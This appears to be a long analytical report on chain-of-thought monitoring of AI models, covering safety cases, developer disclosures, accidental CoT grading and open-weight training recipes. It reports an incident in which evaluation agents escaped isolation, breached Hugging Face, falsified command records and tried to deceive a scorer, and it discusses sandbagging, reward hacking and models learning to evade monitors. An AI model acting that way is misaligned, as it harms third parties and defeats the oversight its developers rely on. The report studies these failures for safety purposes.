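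An evaluation suite takes a lot of work to build, but it is probably a smaller part of the switching cost than that work suggests, because other developers can now run most of OpenAI's tests for much less than OpenAI spent on them. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the metric, leaving out tests that relied on private or restricted data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using these tests on another model, Beam. It compares Beam with Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, chosen partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought, and reports that Beam matched it on the process tasks.

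The suite would also keep some of its value after a switch, because the same tests can compare a monitor that sees only actions with one that sees everything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* makes this comparison for looped models. OpenAI suggests also using the tests to assess monitors based on a model's internal activity.

Giving up readable reasoning makes it harder for a developer to share expertise with others. Guan and colleagues describe an error in their own earlier work, which tested models for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Monitorability on this test seemed to fall late in training. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on the test, so the metric counted random variation as an effect of the intervention, and the monitor could find no reasoning to explain it. The team now collects 30 responses with the intervention and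 30 without, uses 60% of each set to decide whether the intervention had an effect, and calculates the score from the rest. After the correction, too few valid cases remained from about step 600 onwards to report a result.

A less experienced team might have concluded that its model was learning to hide its reasoning. Staff who can find such errors would still be useful for checking other kinds of monitor, but skill at interpreting written reasoning would lose much of its value. These staff may also argue within the company for keeping readable reasoning, which could make a switch harder even if it satisfied the inequality.

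### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic adopted this definition from the UK AI Safety Institute. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sketches how readable reasoning could support one. In outline:

1. The model cannot cause a given catastrophe without using its chain of thought.
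2. If it uses its chain of thought to work towards that catastrophe, a monitor will detect it.
3. The developer can therefore stop the model in time.

Schulz's example is a model that tries to copy itself off the company's servers. The developer would first test whether the model could do this without writing any reasoning. If it couldn't, the developer would test whether a monitor caught the reasoning it needed. This argument covers only one danger, and a complete safety case would need to address every other route to catastrophe.

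The text doesn't have to record everything the model computes. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can also compute 2 × 2 can still follow the work. Hidden reasoning threatens the argument only if the model can use it to do something dangerous.

Full latent reasoning undermines both premises, since the model might plan the catastrophe without writing anything. Schulz leaves open the possibility that the vectors could be translated into something readable, which could restore the argument. With a small loop, the developer would have to test again what the model can do without its chain of thought, but the argument could still hold if the model still failed.

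The argument has problems even for ordinary models. In the test without reasoning, a model might use its answer as a scratchpad and appear more capable than it is, or deliberately underperform and appear less capable. Schulz also cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which enough reinforcement learning against a monitor taught models to evade it completely. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) directly challenges the second premise by reporting monitoring failures on tasks where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer.

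A developer that switches to latent reasoning therefore gives up a possible safety argument that still needs a lot of work. How much it loses depends on how soon it would need that argument. While a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its developer can simply say so, and Schulz notes that developers have mostly relied on this. The leading developers will probably lose that option first. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A fast follower would face the same problem later, whether or not it had invested in monitoring.

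### Promises

Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitorability remained an important part of its safety strategy. According to Gizmodo, Astra's system card also says that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". The company did not say how it would set the limit.

Abandoning these commitments would embarrass OpenAI, particularly because it has asked the rest of the industry to preserve monitorability. But one promise lapses if the company changes its strategy, and outsiders couldn't tell when it had broken the other. The commitments add to *L*, but probably less than a firm commitment to an architecture or a minimum score would. A developer that has promised nothing avoids this embarrassment, but it must still meet any legal duties that apply to it.

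### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI says monitoring is valuable, but the Hugging Face incident showed that the company had not always used it where its models were most dangerous. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026.

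METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI's CoT monitors were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had been monitoring many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents. Its technical report describes the earlier monitoring as focused on coding rather than research workloads. On either account, OpenAI had invested substantially in CoT monitoring but had not applied it to some very capable agents running with reduced safeguards.

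Before July, OpenAI was getting less from its monitoring than its research would suggest, because a monitor can't catch anything when it isn't running. The incident also showed that it might get much more, as OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is probably optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour, and METR did not check the claim. But the agents were often open about what they were doing. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

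Earlier detection helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several such signs.

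Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that CoT monitoring offers little practical protection because spotting something in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example, with a g-mean² of 0.72, were run on a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contained misbehaviour. It would correctly flag 800 of those and wrongly flag 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. OpenAI's new system deals with this by passing suspicious cases from lightweight detectors to more compute-intensive automated investigators before alerting staff. That is a reasonable answer to Küsters, but OpenAI's claim about a day's warning doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how well the system works.

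OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules make it harder for OpenAI to give up readable reasoning later, because more of its safety procedures now depend on the monitors.

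### Investigating afterwards

Readable reasoning was also useful after the attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts that included raw chains of thought. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at some point falsified the record to make it look as though it had run a different command, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

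The investigation would have been harder with only records of the agents' actions. Those records were sometimes wrong, and even an accurate list of commands wouldn't have explained why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the scorer. The investigation was still difficult with the reasoning available, because the transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

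To get this benefit, a developer needs to have kept transcripts that someone can read, but it doesn't need to have built live monitors. Even a developer that has never monitored its models could badly regret losing this benefit after its first serious incident.

### What could replace the text

Monitoring agents' actions might replace some of what a developer loses. OpenAI's auto-review system uses a second model to check proposed actions that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Safeguards other than CoT monitoring might therefore have prevented much of the damage in this kind of incident.

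*Monitoring Monitorability* found action-only monitoring much weaker. But many of its tests measure whether a monitor can tell why a model's behaviour changed, whereas a security team may only need to know that an agent is using stolen credentials. Action monitoring is a better substitute for readable reasoning when the act is plainly forbidden than when it looks innocent unless the motive is known, as when a model deliberately gives a weak answer.

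Probes are the other main candidate. OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. These don't need readable text to run, so OpenAI already has part of a replacement. But the later stages still read whatever reasoning is available. A developer would also have to check that its classifiers worked on a new architecture, and high accuracy there can be misleading, as it was in Fatima's experiment. Tomek Korbak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now".

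*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his colleague Jakub Pachocki as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade them. If this trend continues, *M* will shrink even for a developer that never changes its architecture, and the condition for switching will become easier to meet, however much the developer has spent on its monitors.

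## What developers disclose about monitoring, and what outside assessors find

Outsiders can't directly observe how much a developer would lose by giving up its monitors, so they estimate it from what the company publishes and lets others inspect. These estimates can be too high or too low. By July 2026 OpenAI had published a good deal of research on CoT monitoring, but its monitors were not running on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A company that publishes nothing may still have engineers who read transcripts every day to find out why a training run went wrong. What a developer publishes, or doesn't, is therefore weak evidence of whether it monitors and whether its monitors cover the work that matters.

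### An audit of three companies

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest compared the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. In November, Davies and Bearman (2026) published an update under the same title that covers disclosures up to mid-October.

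They treat monitoring as dependent on five conditions in sequence, so if an early one fails, the later ones no longer matter. The chain of thought has to exist, and the model has to need it for complex reasoning. People have to be able to read it. It has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation the model performed. A monitor has to catch harmful behaviour by reading it, and has to do better with the text than by watching the model's actions alone.

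For the first condition, the July paper asked developers to give outsiders access to the chain of thought. For the other four, it asked them to report one indicator each:

- **Naturalness** is how easily a person can follow the text. The November version proposes an average score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), given by a language model whose ratings researchers have checked against human ones.
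- **Faithfulness** needs several tests, because a chain of thought can mislead in several ways. One test plants a cue that influences the answer and checks whether the model admits to using it. Another alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer gets worse. A third paraphrases the reasoning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have been carrying hidden information.
- **Detection** is the share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitor.
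- **Uplift** is how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought as well as the actions.

The update counts outside access as a fifth indicator and expands it to include details of the model's architecture, partly in response to looped transformers.

The researchers chose these indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, how mature the measurement methods are, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how willing a developer would be to publish it. Access to the chain of thought scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Architecture details got 17, with only 2 for willingness to publish. One author assigned the scores, the other reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. Nobody scored the candidates independently, and the researchers defined only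 the ends of each scale, so small differences in the totals mean little.

Davies and Bearman checked the three companies' latest system cards and the past year's research against the five indicators. All three companies got full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four. A partial mark usually means a company reports on only one domain or method, puts the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gives summaries instead of raw data.

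No company reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman stress that at least one company has reported each indicator, which they take as a sign that full reporting is feasible. But each has been reported only if partial reports count, because by their own scoring, companies have reported four of the five only partially. The scoring is also coarse. Google DeepMind got only partial credit for naturalness, though Davies and Bearman say its legibility reporting already matches their proposal.

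More seriously, the audit leaves out coverage, meaning how much of a model's activity the monitors see. A company could get full marks for a monitor it rarely switches on. Davies and Bearman acknowledge the problem. They cite, for example, METR's October 2026 red-teaming of OpenAI's internal monitoring (a deliberate attempt to defeat it), which found weaknesses in coverage. The Hugging Face incident exposed the same kind of weakness.

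### What the three companies report

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about where its monitors run. In 2025, it described tracking a model's reward hacking during training, including two hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI promises "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including chains of thought, in its internal development and use of such models. It also says it has added misalignment monitoring to all external use in which Astra uses tools. Because these claims describe coverage, they are more useful than another benchmark score for estimating what OpenAI would lose if it could no longer monitor chains of thought.

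OpenAI was also the first developer to report uplift as part of a standard model release, in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. It has continued to do so, and it reports how monitors perform both when a model is trying to evade them and when it isn't.

Anthropic publishes comparisons of monitors with and without access to a model's reasoning, using SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by AI agents. It also scores unfaithful thinking in its automated audits of model behaviour. Davies and Bearman report that these audits consistently find some unfaithful thinking, though less in Anthropic's more powerful models. They also cite Anthropic's own assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents for another kind of failure, in which a monitor reads the relevant reasoning but accepts the model's argument that its actions are permissible. This can happen even when the chain of thought is faithful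 and readable.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe Google DeepMind's "significant investment" in CoT monitoring. Their safety team built the tool that rates legibility and worked with Google's security teams to add monitors to the agents the company uses internally. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in June that it monitors its models' visible chain of thought and tracks the share of misbehaviour caught, the time taken to respond and the share of traffic covered, which is the figure missing from the audit.

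Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports, which may reflect its view of which tests matter. Like Korbak and colleagues, Shah and Farquhar base their case for CoT monitoring on models needing to reason in their chain of thought to do hard tasks, and they see unfaithful reasoning as mostly a problem on easy ones. They still think CoT monitoring might fail. If it does, they plan to rely next on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer.

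OpenAI reported that Astra's CoT controllability was "substantially higher" than that of two earlier models. Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1 under whichever prompt worked best, and Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. These results suggest that the problem is growing faster at OpenAI, but the companies' tests differed, which makes the results hard to compare and could account for some of the gap.

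All three have also published bad news about their own models. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability for Astra, Google DeepMind called Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. These reports make the companies' disclosures more credible, but a company that measures monitorability and publishes the result can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

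### What outsiders get to see

Researchers can't check a company's scores without the reasoning that produced them. Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep this reasoning private, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore ask that only qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, be given access.

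In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and privately described how they monitored their own use of AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made it highly robust.

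This was much deeper access than the public gets, but METR designed the exercise as a pilot and says it did not provide robust accountability. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and held back some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment. The published report therefore doesn't show which of the four companies monitors best, or whether a missing company declined to take part, dropped out or was never invited.

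Government bodies also have some access. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute that includes sharing proprietary models and data, and the two have worked together on CoT monitorability. The public learns from such arrangements that an outside body has access, but often not what it found.

### Accidental grading of the chain of thought

The audit has no indicator for CoT grading, although Davies and Bearman call optimization pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning. They gave this pressure the lowest possible mark for verifiability because outsiders can't see what a company rewards in training. The public therefore learns about CoT grading only if a developer notices and reports it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had graded chains of thought by accident.

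Of the two errors, Anthropic's affected the larger share of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. With an earlier model, Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid exposing the chain of thought in this way.

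Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the main fault in a few hours by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function received. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). But the same check would almost certainly have missed the earlier fault, because at a rate of 0.01%, 100 examples would have had only about a 1% chance of including a faulty one.

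Redwood thinks Anthropic let this happen more than once, despite its reputation for safety work, because the claims in its risk report did not rely much on CoT monitorability, so protecting it was not a top priority. This makes it harder to divide developers into those that monitor and those that don't. Anthropic publishes monitorability results, but fewer of its safety arguments seem to have depended on readable reasoning, so in terms of the inequality, it may have less to replace than its publications suggest.

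Anthropic's monitoring may also be less valuable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks the main cause is ordinary training pressure on the models' answers, which also affects their reasoning because the models don't sharply separate thinking from answering. He considers the accidents a smaller factor.

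The same post praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping such pressure off its chains of thought. This was a reasonable inference, since OpenAI's models wrote openly about misbehaving and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard on the problem, but it was partly wrong. OpenAI later built an automatic detector for CoT grading, ran it on past training and found that some of the language models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

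OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It had two main arguments:

1. Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the scores the graders gave.
2. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was unaffected. It did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

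OpenAI also described several experiments in which CoT grading did not change various properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, and estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern comes from effects that OpenAI's methods could have missed.

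One such effect is a very slight bias in the grader. OpenAI compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not. But two graders that can't see it might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. An effect of that size could still matter in a large enough training run. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, the effect would amount to 10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens of training against the chain of thought. The reviewer thinks this may exceed the amount used in almost all research on how quickly such training does damage. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

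The training may also have caused damage that doesn't show up in the monitorability score. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while reasoning as openly as before about everything else. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed this or some similarly worrying admission at about 3%. OpenAI's experiments covered properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, which may change at a different rate from rare admissions. A monitor would probably still catch such a model when it tried to do something harmful. But researchers would have lost an early warning that the model had bad aims, and later models trained on its outputs might learn to do the same.

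OpenAI's conclusion that the harm was small is probably right, though accepting it partly depends on trusting the company. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of the post and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but it gave no supporting evidence for several of its reassurances. The reviewer says the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

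Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Training a new model on an old one's outputs, or rewarding answers in ways that also affect the reasoning, might easily do more damage than this accident did. A developer could therefore keep a promise never to grade the chain of thought and still end up with a model that is hard to monitor. In a different approach from Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar describe a framework for working out when a developer can optimise the chain of thought without seriously threatening its legibility.

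### Developers outside the audit

Davies and Bearman audited only three American-owned companies, so their results don't cover the other nine developers compared here. The broadest outside assessment to include some of the others is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. None of the indicators is specifically about CoT monitoring. The closest is "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", one of four that make up the grade for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all received an F.

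These Fs reflect the reviewers' judgment that six companies' measures were not good enough, which can be true even of a company with working monitors. The grade combines four indicators, and some reviewers doubted the value of CoT monitoring altogether because "detection is not prevention". The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), said in December that the talk of existential risk at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai had not yet led to "credible internal monitoring and control interventions", although OpenAI had published evidence of its CoT monitor catching reward hacking nine months earlier.

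The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose, because they rest largely on public material, supplemented by a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. The other five companies did, including Z.ai. If one of the four non-respondents reads its models' reasoning but has never written about it, the reviewers would have had little chance of finding out.

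A company's nationality is a poor guide to its score. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, ahead of the three companies with failing grades, which come from three different continents: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use of its models. They said Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Neither company has published a full safety framework. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they accused Mistral's leaders of consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI.

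The index does not grade Moonshot AI, Xiaomi or ByteDance, the audit does not cover them, and they did not take part in METR's exercise.

Outsiders can still study many of these developers' models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "No company involvement", whereas METR worked with the developers to evaluate GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7. A developer that publishes its model's weights and leaves the reasoning readable gives everyone much of what Davies and Bearman ask for under their first indicator. The three leading companies got only partial marks on that indicator.

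### Twelve developers compared

The table shows what the developers' statements and the outside assessments establish. A dash marks a point that neither the audit nor Redwood Research's reviews address. The developer may still be acting on that point, and may even have disclosed what it does.

| Developer | Monitoring in training | Monitoring in deployment | Monitorability scores | Policy on CoT grading | Third-party access to traces |
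|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required when its most capable models use tools | Internal use of Astra, and external use with tools | Include detection and uplift | Tries to avoid it and scans training runs for it | METR, and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic | – | Described privately to METR | Include detection, uplift and faithfulness | Treated recent cases as errors | METR |
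| Google DeepMind | – | Reads visible reasoning and monitors internal agents | Include legibility, detection and uplift | Has a framework for when optimising the text is safe | METR |
| Meta | – | Described privately to METR | – | – | METR |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | METR has had access to models |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | METR tested models without the company |
| Moonshot AI | – | – | – | – | Anyone can read Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning |
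| Z.ai | – | – | – | – | Anyone can read GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Mistral, Xiaomi | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash in the table can be misleading. Anthropic has one in the first column even though it has monitors and publishes test results for them, because the audit covered how well monitors perform, not where they run. Meta's row would have even fewer entries if METR had not run its exercise.

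The table can be misread in two ways that exaggerate the divide between developers. Taking a dash as proof that a company doesn't monitor understates what it would lose by switching to latent reasoning. Anthropic's risk report suggests that it is also a mistake to take published scores as proof that a company depends on its monitors, because this overstates what the company would lose. A reader who made both mistakes would conclude that the leading American companies have a great deal to protect and everyone else has almost nothing. The claim about what developers would lose by switching depends on that conclusion.

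Reports of problems are also biased because they depend on developers noticing the problems. Anthropic and OpenAI know about their accidental CoT grading because they looked for it or eventually noticed it. A developer that has never checked its training for such grading has nothing to report, and may have done far more of it. So the lack of similar admissions from xAI or DeepSeek is no reason to think their models' reasoning is more trustworthy.

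The uncertainty matters most for Z.ai, because its GLM-5.4 is one of the two test cases for the claim. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute credits the company with reducing some threats from internal use, but doesn't say whether this includes reading its models' reasoning. Z.ai may have had little monitoring to lose when it adopted a looped transformer, but its low grade in the index doesn't establish that.

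## How open-weight developers train and use reasoning traces

Open-weight developers publish little about whether they monitor their models' reasoning, but several describe in detail how they train it. Their technical reports show what kind of reasoning each developer selected, whether it rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, and how it planned to use that text.

Most of the recipes have a similar outline. The developer first fine-tunes a text-predicting model on worked examples of reasoning, a step known as the cold start. It then applies reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, and after that to general requests, using a reward model to score the responses. Many developers also use distillation to combine several versions of a model or to train smaller ones.

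### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without rewarding the content of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

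For R1 itself, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and used them as a cold start. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek rewarded the model for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the right language, so a 1,000-word chain with 50 words in the wrong language earned 0.95. This reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. The cold start also hurt performance at first. The AIME score after that step was only 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples, but later training raised it to 79.8%.

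DeepSeek then had the model generate new training examples and discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Finally, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, using reward models for general requests in the last 400. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, but applied the safety reward model to the reasoning as well.

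DeepSeek deliberately showed the reasoning to the safety model, which is CoT grading. Anthropic and OpenAI later treated similar exposure as a mistake. DeepSeek probably did a modest amount of this grading. If the last stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 responses per step, the final 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, and the safety model scored only some of them. DeepSeek had an engineering reason to keep this training short, because it found that more training against the reward models could lead to reward hacking.

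It is hard to tell how much this changed R1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained the safety model on responses it had labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. Penalising unsafe reasoning could teach a model to leave dangerous content out of its chain of thought. It is less clear that the penalty would teach a model to hide an intention to cheat on a coding test, which is closer to what OpenAI monitors for.

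### Qwen3, GLM-5 and others

Alibaba built Qwen3's cold-start data by filtering. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it had an earlier reasoning model attempt each problem several times and removed responses that

- reached a wrong answer,
- contained a lot of repetition,
- clearly guessed without adequate reasoning,
- had reasoning that was inconsistent with the summary,
- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately, or
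- looked suspiciously similar to questions reserved for validation.

The consistency filter should help monitoring, because it favours examples in which the reasoning matches the answer. The effect of the guesswork filter is less clear, because it removes responses that contain open guesses but can let through correct guesses presented as reasoning. A model trained on the remaining examples might guess less often, or it might guess just as often but show it less in its reasoning.

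Alibaba kept the cold start small to avoid limiting what the model could learn later. It then used 3,995 problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning, and the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Further fine-tuning taught the model to answer with or without reasoning. The final stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used fixed rules and reward models, but the report doesn't specify whether the reward models saw the reasoning.

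Some safety researchers assume that they did, because Chinese rules on model output might push Alibaba to clean up reasoning that anyone can read. DeepSeek's practice only partly supports this inference. DeepSeek operates under the same rules, and it showed the reasoning to its safety model but not to its helpfulness model.

Z.ai also does not say whether its reward models read the reasoning. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes binary rewards for outcomes on maths, science and coding problems, followed by training on agent tasks and then on general requests. In the general stage, Z.ai aimed to reduce factual errors, logical inconsistencies and clumsy language, and to make responses empathetic and natural. It used responses by human experts as examples of style. If the reward models did read the reasoning, this stage would have put considerable pressure on the reasoning to sound good.

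Two other Chinese developers have put more obvious pressure on the reasoning. MiniMax trained its M1 model's chain of thought against a reward model that favoured length, and had to recalibrate the reward model as M1 learned to write more to earn reward. Moonshot AI penalised length so heavily in Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning ran to a paragraph at most. The later Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length, so the K2 penalty is weak evidence about that model.

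### Distillation and the chain of thought

Some of the newer recipes put pressure on every token through on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and the training software compares the probability the student gave each token with the probability a teacher model would have given it. In GLM-5, the training signal for a token *y* is

log (teacher's probability of *y* / student's probability of *y*)

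If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write that token. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, and the student becomes less likely to write it.

Z.ai uses earlier versions of the same model as teachers to help it recover skills that later training has weakened. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from several teachers, each trained for a different domain. DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten teachers and compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

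If distillation of this kind covers the reasoning as well as the answer, it makes the student's chain of thought more like the teacher's, even though it involves no judgment of whether a thought is acceptable. If the teacher has learned to leave something out of its reasoning, the student could learn to leave it out too. Redwood Research warned about this kind of indirect damage.

### Does ordinary training make reasoning easier to monitor?

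Some of the training these developers did may have made their models easier to monitor, though they did not set out to do this. Earlier studies had found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested when this happens.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format. They varied the training data and measured monitorability during training, mainly with hint-based tests like OpenAI's intervention evaluations. The table gives the average change in g-mean², which combines a monitor's true positive and true negative rates.

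| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to show a gain even when nothing has changed. The differences between types of data are more informative. Science training made Qwen3-4B considerably harder to monitor on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training after the other types raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the smaller model, although this also meant more training in total.

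Getting better at tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor, and on some tests performance and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Monitorability tended to rise as the model's responses became less varied and as its reasoning and answers attended more to the prompt. Attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. A model could therefore get a good monitorability score by closely following the prompt, including any hint, while its reasoning contributed little to the answer. To check for this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and tested whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they agreed on maths but less consistently on other tasks.

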